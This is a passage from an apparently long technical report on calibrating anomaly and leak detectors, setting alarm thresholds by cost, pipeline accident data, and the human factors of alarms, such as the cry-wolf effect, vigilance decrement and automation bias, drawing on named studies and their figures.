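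Eight other classifiers had the same problem. The best accuracy was 62%, and the lowest false-alarm rate was 16%. The auditors warn against applying these rates to real pipelines, since they come from one small rig and a single recording of each condition. The flaw in the original test matters beyond this rig, however, because a working pipeline regularly runs under combinations of flow, pressure and product that were absent from the training data. An accuracy figure therefore means little to its operator unless the test held out whole operating conditions.

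A learned detector can also check the inspection itself. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built one for a Spot robot that reads gauges. The detector checks whether the camera has a good enough view to read the gauge, not whether the pressure is dangerous. This matters because a misread gauge can hide a fault.

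The team trained one model on 14 videos of good views and another on 14 videos of known problems, such as a half-hidden gauge. Each model predicts the next frame of a video, and its prediction error is the score. If both models predict a video badly, the detector labels it an anomaly, which in these tests meant glare, shadow or blur. The robot can then zoom in, or return to a badly placed gauge later, without asking a person for help.

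The team tested the detector on 135 videos, using thresholds based on scores from a separate set of calibration videos. With the thresholds at the 90th percentile of those scores, the detector labelled about 91% of the test videos in each category correctly. At the 95th percentile, it got between 76% and 89% right. At the highest calibration score, it identified none of the anomalies or known problems. The team compared these settings on the same 135 videos, so 91% is probably optimistic for a new site.

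### How much normal data a threshold needs

A company may want to limit false alarms to 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many normal samples are needed to support such a target without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose an engineer runs the detector on *m* normal images and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true false-alarm rate can still be above the target *α* if, by luck, none of those images came from the top-scoring share *α* of all normal images. The probability of that is (1 − *α*) multiplied by itself *m* times. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, the engineer therefore needs

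(1 − *α*)^*m* ≤ 0.05

For a 10% target, 29 images are enough. A 1% target takes 299, and a 0.1% target takes 2,995.

These numbers are large for a robot that visits each machine once every day or two. Shell's robot took about 100 readings at each of its 20 points in six months. If every point has its own threshold, 100 readings cannot support a target false-alarm rate below about 3%. In the earlier example of 1,000 checks a day, half of the alerts would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 2,100, but supporting that rate would take about 6,300 readings. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent and that normal conditions stay the same. Ten images from one sunny morning are much less useful than ten from different months, and a new camera or a change in the process means collecting the readings again.

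A detector can keep false alarms low and still miss many defects. Deng tested three detectors on factory images from three kinds of optical inspection, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The average rates were between 5% and 7%, but the share of small defects that raised an alarm ranged from 9% to 71%. One detector missed 29% of the small defects despite scoring 0.974 on the field's usual benchmark, where 1 means that every defective image scores higher than every normal one. Its detection rate varied from 46% to 88% depending on which normal images Deng used to set it up.

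A highlight can mislead a reviewer even when it overlaps a defect. Deng found that the area that produced the score overlapped the actual defect in 230 of 378 alarms. But when Deng compared the same areas with defects from other images, they overlapped about as often in eight of the nine combinations of detector and inspection type. A detector that responds to the same region of every image will often overlap a defect if defects tend to occur there. A reviewer who sees a highlight over a scratch can't tell from that image alone whether the detector responded to the scratch or to the region.

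### Setting the threshold by cost

A false-alarm target is still an arbitrary number unless it reflects what errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that there is a fault, given the reading. Sending an alert costs C_false if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Staying silent costs C_miss if there is a fault, or *p* × C_miss on average. The alert is the cheaper choice when

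*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a check costs $500 and a missed fault costs $1 million, an alert is worth raising when the probability of a fault exceeds 500 ÷ 1,000,500, or about 1 in 2,000. At that threshold, checking 2,000 alerts costs $1 million and prevents one loss of $1 million, so the company breaks even although 1,999 of the alerts are false. Readings further above the threshold are more likely to be real faults, so precision across all alerts is higher than 1 in 2,000, but a well-set system can still raise mostly false alarms. If every alert meant stopping a pipeline at a cost of $50,000, the threshold would rise to 1 in 21, so it makes sense to begin with a cheap check.

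Most detectors produce a score and not a probability. Bayes' rule turns the condition into one that compares two likelihoods. With *b* as the base rate, the software should send an alert when

likelihood of the reading with a fault ÷ likelihood without one > ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (C_false ÷ C_miss)

With the same costs and a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the right-hand side is about 1, so any reading more typical of a fault than of normal operation justifies an alert. If faults are 100 times rarer, the reading has to be about 100 times more typical of a fault than of normal operation.

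Chraim and colleagues used these two likelihoods to detect gas leaks, but tuned the alarm by trial and error rather than by cost. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries a 2015 copyright, so the equipment is more than a decade old. The team placed 20 wireless propane sensors about four metres apart at a training site in Texas and released gas 60 times over three days, for two minutes at a time. Software multiplied the sensors' likelihoods together, once assuming a leak and once assuming none, and looked for stretches in which the results departed from their usual pattern. It raised an alarm if enough of these stretches occurred close together.

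The best settings detected 55 of the 60 leaks, with seven false alarms and an average delay of 108 seconds. By then, a two-minute release was nearly over. The team chose those settings after trying many on the same data, so a new trial would probably produce worse results. The share of alarms that were real, 55 out of 62, was high only because the team staged 20 leaks a day. The seven false alarms came in three days. At that rate, a plant with one real leak a year would also get about 850 false alarms. Chraim and colleagues wanted no more than one false alarm per plant per month and blamed the sensors. Gusts of wind could shift a reading by hundreds of parts per million, and in one test a sensor inside the gas cloud showed no response while an identical one four metres away detected the leak.

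The cost rule assumes that people answer every alert equally well. If they act on only a share *r* of real alerts, the expected saving from an alert falls to *r* × *p* × C_miss. If *r* also falls as false alarms build up, each false alarm costs more than the $500 check, because it makes every later alert less useful. Shaw and colleagues and API/AOPL warn that an oversensitive system can hide a leak by conditioning controllers to assume alarms are false. An engineer who ignores these effects will set the threshold too low.

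### Probability of detection

To use the cost rule, an engineer also has to know how the detector responds to real faults. For in-line inspection tools, the usual summary is a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance that the tool reports a flaw of a given size. Engineers run the tool through pipe with flaws of known size, or dig up part of a line after a run and compare the steel with the tool's report. They record each flaw as a hit or a miss and fit a curve, often of the form

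POD(*s*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ ln *s*))

where *s* is the size of the flaw, such as the depth of a corrosion pit as a share of the wall thickness. The constants β₀ and β₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. As an illustration, suppose a tool detects half of the pits that are 10% deep and 90% of those that are 20% deep. The curve through those two points gives these results:

| Depth of pit | Chance of detection | Expected misses among 1,000 such pits |
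|---|---|---|
| 5% of the wall | 10% | 900 |
| 10% | 50% | 500 |
| 20% | 90% | 100 |
| 40% | 99% | about 12 |

Most of the misses are shallow pits, which the next run may find after they have grown. But the curve never quite reaches 100%, so a long line with many deep pits will probably have some that the tool missed. If two runs were independent, both would miss only 1% of the pits that are 20% deep. A second run helps less than that, since a tool that missed a pit because of its shape will probably miss it again.

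The fitted curve is itself uncertain, so engineers often quote the size at which they are 95% confident of detecting at least 90% of flaws. To demonstrate this without fitting a curve, they would need to detect all of 29 flaws of that size. This is the same number as for Deng's 10% target because the calculation is the same, with misses in place of false alarms.

A single detection rate doesn't show this dependence on size. The propane releases in Texas ranged from 1.35 to 1,020 pounds an hour, and the detection rate of 55 out of 60 covers all of them. Chraim and colleagues left the effect of flow rate and nozzle size to future research, so a plant manager cannot tell from the result how small a leak the system would find.

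### Who finds pipeline leaks first

Engineers make the flaws and leaks in these tests on purpose, but the evidence for working pipelines comes from accident reports. Shaw and colleagues used reports that US companies filed between January 2010 and July 2012 to count who or what first identified 197 releases along the routes of pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids. They looked separately at the 28 largest releases from the pipe wall or its seams, each above the average of 29,230 gallons.

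| First to identify the release | All 197 | The 28 larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Leak detection software or SCADA | 23 (12%) | 11 (39%) |
| Controller | 10 (5%) | 2 (7%) |
| Company staff, contractors and patrols in the field | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Public and emergency responders | 59 (30%) | 8 (29%) |
| Whoever caused the damage | 11 (6%) | 0 |
| Pressure tests and other means | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Not recorded | 32 (16%) | 0 |

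Where leak detection software was working, it helped to detect 17 of 86 releases, or 20%, whether or not it was first. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's 2005 statement that designers set the alarms so that virtually every real leak triggers one. Many of the leaks were probably too small to detect, since half of the releases from pipe walls and seams were of about 1,000 gallons or less. Some companies may also have made their systems less sensitive to get rid of false alarms. The draft of the study described systems that no longer raised false alarms but also produced "virtually no alarms of any kind", except for large ruptures. API/AOPL answered that this was not true of all operators' pipelines.

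Their main objection was that the study did not highlight the difference between small and large releases. Software was first to detect 12% of all releases but 39% of the larger ones. This matters because the 28 larger releases accounted for 90% of the volume lost from pipe walls and seams. The contractors replied, in PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses*, that readers could find the figures in the study. Even among the 28 larger releases, people outside the control room were first to notice 15.

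API/AOPL also complained that the study included very small spills, for which the accident form has no question about how the company found out. This makes little difference, since leaving out the 32 reports with no answer raises the control room's share only from 17% to 20%. Another complaint was that the contractors had interviewed only nine of about 350 liquid pipeline operators. That weakens the study's findings about industry practice, but not its accident counts.

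The dispute about benefits is harder to settle. The study assumed that leak detection would cut the cost of a spill by 75%, a figure that API/AOPL called arbitrary. The contractors defended it by saying that at least 75% of a typical spill has escaped before the operator knows about it. The associations reviewed 11 of the larger spills and concluded that in seven, most of the liquid drained out after the line was shut down. Faster detection would have saved little in those cases, though placing valves closer together might have saved more.

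According to API/AOPL, additional leak detection software would have reduced none of the 11 spills. Sensors outside the pipe might have helped with four, which made up 59% of the total volume, although the associations also regarded such sensors as unproven on long pipelines. Nearly nine tenths of those four spills' volume came from one spill, in which an Enbridge pipeline lost 843,444 gallons of crude oil. API/AOPL reported that both SCADA and the leak detection software had raised alarms, and staff dismissed them. Yet the accident data list this spill as the largest that SCADA did not detect, so at least one recorded detection failure was actually a mistake by staff.

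## What frequent false alarms do to the people who receive them

People in control rooms can fail to act on a real alarm because of an alarm flood, a burst of alarms that arrives faster than one person can assess. They can also fail to act because of alarm fatigue, in which they respond more slowly, less often or less carefully after many unimportant alarms. A plant can have either problem without the other, and the two need different remedies.

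### Too many alarms at once

Most benchmarks for alarm rates come from two documents. One is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, 2024), and the other is ISA-18.2, an American standard. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, both give 12 new alarms an hour as the most that one operator can manage over the long run, and such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), draws on both to define an alarm flood, which typically starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

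EEMUA has also recommended a stricter average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports a survey of 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third met that target, another quarter had one or two alarms per ten minutes, and the rest, roughly four in ten, had more.

Alarms come much faster in emergencies. Operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia normally received 300 to 400 alarms a day, but one incident produced 8,500, according to *Alarm handling*, HPOG's briefing note for the oil and gas industry. That was 12 a minute for nearly 12 hours. HPOG warns that operators who face even ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list.

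In July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, found in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens also lacked a process overview, which would have helped the operators work out what was happening without reading every alarm. But HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident.

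Skilled operators cope with a flood of alarms by using only some of them. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once. The skilled operator never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. The operator started from the most probable explanation and checked a few readings against it. This is efficient when all seven alarms have the same cause, but an operator who works this way could overlook an unrelated fault.

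Every alarm in a flood can be correct. When a large pump stops, the pressure, flow and temperature downstream may all go out of range, and more accurate sensors would not reduce the number of alarms. Alarms can also be infrequent but mostly false. The detector in the earlier example of 1,000 checks a day raised about 20 alerts a day, less than one an hour, which easily meets the benchmarks. But it raised 42 false alerts for each real one, and a company that monitors only the alarm rate would not notice this.

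### How people respond to alarms they doubt

Psychologists distinguish between compliance, which means acting when the machine raises an alert, and reliance, which means not checking for oneself when the machine is silent. The distinction comes from Joachim Meyer's work in the early 2000s. It suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

The effect of false alarms on compliance is often called the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), with students who had to respond to alarms while working on another task. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share, answering roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The other 10% answered all or none.

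People who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true make more wrong decisions than necessary, unless they can tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 75% of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, while someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they did mental arithmetic to order supplies and had five seconds to decide what to do with each container that went through a quality check. An automatic system showed a red light if it judged the product faulty and a green light if not. In every condition, it detected 80% of the faulty containers and gave a false alarm on 40% of the good ones.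 The researchers varied the system's precision from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. The students knew the precision but could not check whether an alarm was correct.

When precision was 70% or 90%, most students answered nearly every alarm. When it was 10%, students answered about 16% of alarms by the second half of the experiment. Across the three groups with a precision of 50% or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine in ten alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

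Ignoring the alarms made sense in this experiment because students lost as many points for a false alarm as for a miss. At 10% precision, a student who ignored every alarm would be right 90% of the time and have more time for the arithmetic. The same policy would be terrible in a plant where a missed fault costs 2,000 times as much as a check. People who stop answering alarms may therefore be choosing sensibly based on what affects them, such as interrupted work, rather than on the costs to the plant.

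### False alarms against misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. The researchers asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. The others had a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect.

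| Alert system | Errors in 80 trials | Average response time, all failures | Response time when an alert was correct | Sensitivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system had lower sensitivity than students with no system, meaning they were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They accepted 93% of its correct alerts, but responded so slowly that they had probably checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of its false alarms. Students with the miss-prone system trusted its rare alerts completely and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

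The false-alarm group also tracked the target worse than the perfect-system group before any alert had sounded, and in trials without one. Its system never missed a failure, so these students had no need to watch the gauge while it was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. But this system raised an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so the students had good reason to look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and pointed out that looking early should have made the students' decisions faster, but they were slower.

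Manzey and colleagues found no sign of the same effect. In their first experiment, students trusted the green light about equally at three levels of precision between 10% and 50%. It is therefore uncertain whether false alarms make people trust a machine less when it raises no alert, but the effect of false alarms on how people respond to alerts is much better established.

Results like these led Wickens and Dixon to propose a general rule in 2007: an automated aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is likely to be worse than none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse. The line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

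Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not cross zero. One of them was the published version of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Its false-alarm-prone system made performance worse by 2.23 and 2.37 standard deviations on two measures, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The miss-prone system's effects were −1.01 and +0.37, and neither was statistically significant.

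The rule also has little bearing on equipment that rarely fails. It counts correct silences as successes, so if one check in 2,000 involved a fault, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.95% reliable. The detector in the earlier example is right on 98% of its checks, far above the 70% mark, although only 2.3% of its alerts are real. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. Its reliability was either above or below their whole confidence interval, depending on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft they counted. They found no reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of an aid, so their analysis doesn't supply a replacement rule based on precision.

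### Nurses and air traffic controllers

Some of the clearest workplace evidence comes from hospital monitors. Nurses in a general paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of alarms, often having concluded that the patient needed no further assessment, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). The researchers cited earlier studies that found up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important.

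Another team recorded 551 hours of video in a children's hospital, covering 38 nurses and 100 patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or one in 235, required action. The median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes.

The nurses responded faster to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm, taking 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The researchers thought nurses were using rules of thumb to judge which alarms might be life-threatening. Response times also rose by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift, which would triple them over eight hours if the increase compounds. This suggests that tiredness or accumulated work also contributed. The researchers added that years of exposure to unimportant alarms may matter more than the number in the past few hours. A study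 of one hospital unit cannot test that idea well, because almost everyone who works there has had similar exposure.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records around 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with control centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded later. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

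This is good evidence that professionals can tolerate many false alerts. But between 42% and 72% of each centre's alerts were true, compared with fewer than 1% on the hospital ward, so the study can't show how the same controllers would behave if only one alert in 50 were true. Other air traffic control warnings may come closer to that rate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances, along with 62% of conflict alerts. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded.

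### What changes when people can check

The later experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. The researchers gave 80 new students the same simulated plant but let them check any container by viewing a heat image, which always showed whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't order supplies.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared: students checked most alarms at every precision from 10% to 70%, and none ignored nearly all of them. This surprised the researchers, who had expected students to stop checking when alarms were almost always false. When only 10% of the alarms were real, students made the right decision on 98% of them. At 70% precision they were right on 82%, because they accepted more alarms without checking.

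All this checking reduced the students' other work. In the three groups with the lowest precision, students completed about 61 supply orders on average, nearly a fifth fewer than the 75 in the first experiment, where they could not check. However, this comparison is between different groups of students.

In the third experiment, the researchers made each check take about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked slightly less often but otherwise behaved much the same. In the fourth, checking was quick again, but another 60 students also had to open and close valves in the right order. This extra task had a larger effect than the slower checks. At 10% precision, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

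A busy person may stop checking alerts even when each check is quick, which fits the field evidence reasonably well. An air traffic controller already has both aircraft on the screen, so judging an alert takes little extra effort. A nurse who is with one patient may have to leave the room to check on another. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two jobs also differ in training, staffing and the share of true alarms.

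The students also had advantages that plant operators lack. Their heat images were always correct, and each session lasted less than an hour or so, whereas operators work with alarms for years. An operator who checks a leak alarm against two doubtful flow meters may still not know whether there is a leak. Sending a robot to look at the equipment, as Equans plans to do at offshore wind substations, could therefore help keep people willing to answer alarms, provided that its pictures show clearly whether the alarm is real.

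### Setting the threshold when people stop answering

If an inspection costs $500 and a missed fault costs $1 million, the earlier cost rule sets the alert threshold at a fault probability of about 1 in 2,000. The rule needs two more terms to account for people who stop answering alerts.

Let *r* be the share of alerts that people answer, and let *L* be the expected later loss from one more false alarm because people then answer fewer real alerts. On average, a false alarm costs *r* × C_false in checking plus *L*, and a real alert saves *r* × C_miss. With *p* as the probability of a fault, an alert is worth sending when

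*p* > (C_false + *L* ÷ *r*) ÷ (C_false + *L* ÷ *r* + C_miss)

The threshold rises only if more false alarms make people answer less often. If people always ignore the same share of alerts, *L* is zero and the threshold does not move, because an ignored false alarm takes no time to check.

Suppose a plant has one real alert a year and its operators answer 90% of all alerts. If ten more false alarms a year would reduce that share to 89%, each false alarm adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that operators ignore the real alert, which makes *L* $1,000. The threshold rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 620. With ten real alerts a year, *L* is $10,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 87. The formula leaves out that a real alert may restore some trust, which would lower the threshold.

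The available experiments don't give a precise value for *L*, but we can roughly estimate how much it could matter from the matching behaviour that Bliss and colleagues observed. The next table does this for the earlier detector, which makes 1,000 checks a day and meets a fault in one of every 2,000 checks. It assumes that the scores of healthy and faulty equipment follow two bell curves of equal width, and that people answer a share of alerts equal to the precision.

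| False-alarm rate | Faults that raise an alert | Precision | Faults that raise an alert and get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 71% | 35% |
| 0.001% | 29% | 94% | 27% |

Of these thresholds, the most lenient would catch the most faults if people answered every alert. If they instead match their response rate to the share of alerts that are real, the best threshold is one at which the machine misses half of all faults, and about two thirds of faults still get no response. The table probably exaggerates the problem for alerts that are easy to check, since the students who could check rarely ignored alarms. It also extends the matching rule well below the 25% precision that Bliss and colleagues tested. But it shows why an engineer should not choose a threshold from the detection rate alone.

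### Removing, ranking and grading alarms

Companies can often reduce alarms without making detection worse, because a few badly configured alarms may produce most of the activity. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute. Nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Another 30 were permanently on. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average rate by 26% and left eight alarms permanently on.

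This was an improvement, but the plant still had about seven alarms every ten minutes, several times the recommended maximum. Eliminating the nine busiest alarms would have cut the original rate to about 1.5 every ten minutes. A company might achieve much of that reduction by repairing faulty sensors, or by grouping repeats so that the operator sees one entry instead of 921. However, grouping could hide a real fault among the repeats.

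Ranking alarms by urgency helps people decide which to answer first. In *Alarm management by numbers*, Emerson, a maker of control systems, suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The nurses' quick response to lethal heart rhythm alarms suggests that people do respond to differences in urgency when the categories are meaningful. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of conflict alerts in West African airspace, warns that controllers may come to disregard other warnings too if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as those warnings.

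Another remedy is a likelihood alarm, which shows how likely an alert is to be real. Manzey and colleagues cite research by two of their group, which found that likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information to check. Where people can't check and a miss would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues also recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, as pilots must with collision warnings.

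A likelihood alarm can use the existing sensor, because the detector already calculates a score and an ordinary alert discards most of the information in that score. In the example above, software could show a red alert for scores over the 0.01% threshold and an amber one for scores between the 0.01% and 2% thresholds. Red alerts would come about once every three days, and 71% would be real. Amber alerts would come about 20 times a day, and about 1% would be real. The amber alerts would still include nearly half of all the faults, so a company that let its staff ignore them would lose much of the benefit of the sensitive detector. The company would need an easy way to check them, such as a second photograph.

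## What people miss when the machine stays silent

The detector in the earlier example finds 95% of faults. At 1,000 checks a day, with a fault in one of every 2,000, it misses about one fault every 40 days. The company will catch that fault early only if somebody inspects equipment the detector has passed as healthy.

People often miss problems that the machine fails to flag, for reasons that need different remedies. Their attention fades during a long watch, they overlook problems that rarely occur, and they look less at whatever a dependable machine is checking.

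### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why the Royal Air Force's radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell by about a tenth in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

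Researchers have since reported this decline in workplaces that resemble a pipeline control room. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists nuclear power plants, power transmission control and security camera monitoring. The decline does not always follow Mackworth's curve. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, reports that the detection rate of airport screeners with a high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then dropped faster and faster as the shift went on. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

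Psychologists disagree about the cause. In underload theories, the task is so monotonous that people get bored and their minds wander. In overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories had trouble explaining why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Later underload theories based on mind-wandering avoid this problem.

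An experiment published in 1977 by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives some support to the idea that attention declines more because of overload than boredom. Forty-eight men watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, with 4, 8 or 16 targets on it. Every group had ten signals to detect per half hour. The men watching 16 targets took longer and longer to respond, while those watching 4 or 8 showed no decline. If boredom were the main cause, the emptier screens should have produced the larger decline. However, the experiment measured delays, not misses, and even four moving targets may be more interesting than a pipeline in steady operation.

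Some evidence also supports boredom as a cause. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites a study in which people who reported more mindlessness were worse at detecting infrequent targets. It also cites experiments in which extra tasks made the decline steeper. Overload and boredom may both play a part, perhaps in different jobs. A plant manager who suspects overload would give each controller fewer things to watch, but would give them more to do if boredom seemed the cause. Short watches and regular breaks are safer because they make sense under either theory.

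Part of the decline may come from lapses of attention and a growing reluctance to report a signal, rather than a loss of perception. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which these were more consistent signs of the decline than a reduced ability to tell a signal from the background.

### Faults that people rarely see

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks, in which the signal is brief, from the screening of medical images, in which a reader can take as long as necessary and may find only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. Reviewing photographs of power poles is more like screening, because each photograph stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

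People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how many images in a search task contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

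Most of the effect seems to come from a change in the searcher's criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target, like a detector's threshold. Suppose people who miss 7% of faults also give false alarms on 7% of healthy images. If they become stricter until they miss 30%, with no change in how well they can see, their false alarms fall to about 0.8% under the usual bell-curve model. The next table applies both criteria to 1,000 images, ten of which show a fault, using the earlier costs of $500 for a false alarm and $1 million for a miss.

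| Criterion | Faults missed | False alarms | Total errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to common faults | 0.7 | 69 | 70 | $0.7 million |
| Suited to rare faults | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 | $3 million |

The stricter criterion produces far fewer errors, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it costs the company four times as much. Searchers also decide when to stop looking, and those who expect to find nothing tend to stop sooner.

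*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for deciding shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other things, called sensitivity, did not change reliably. Whether the searchers were novices or professionals, such as radiologists and airport security officers, made no reliable difference either.

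The true effect at work may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others lacked the data needed. The shift was also much larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. An engineer who passes a photograph of a healthy-looking valve usually gets no such feedback. In two recent studies, one of driving hazards and one of blood cells, the shift appeared only when people got feedback.

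Other results on rare targets also vary. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. By contrast, the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

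A good detector makes this problem worse for the person who checks the items it didn't flag. In the example, once the detector has flagged 95% of the faults, only about one in 39,000 of the remaining checks involves a fault. Most experiments on rare targets used rates between 2% and 5%, so they give little idea of how well a person would search when faults are this rare.

### Machines that are usually right

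In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to deal with an engine fault, which the person then had to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers attributed this to complacency, which here means checking an automatic system less than its failures warrant.

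When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, because if watching the gauges had worn people out, those with no other task should have gotten worse at it too. Instead, people seem to have shifted their attention from the gauges to the work the machine was not doing. The busy students in the last experiment by Manzey and colleagues did something similar when they stopped checking alarms.

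Automation bias is a related problem in which people rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with another simulated flight. An aid announced most events that needed a response but omitted some that the instruments still showed. People with the aid missed more of these unannounced events than people without it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, arises mainly when people are handling several tasks at once, and does not go away with simple practice.

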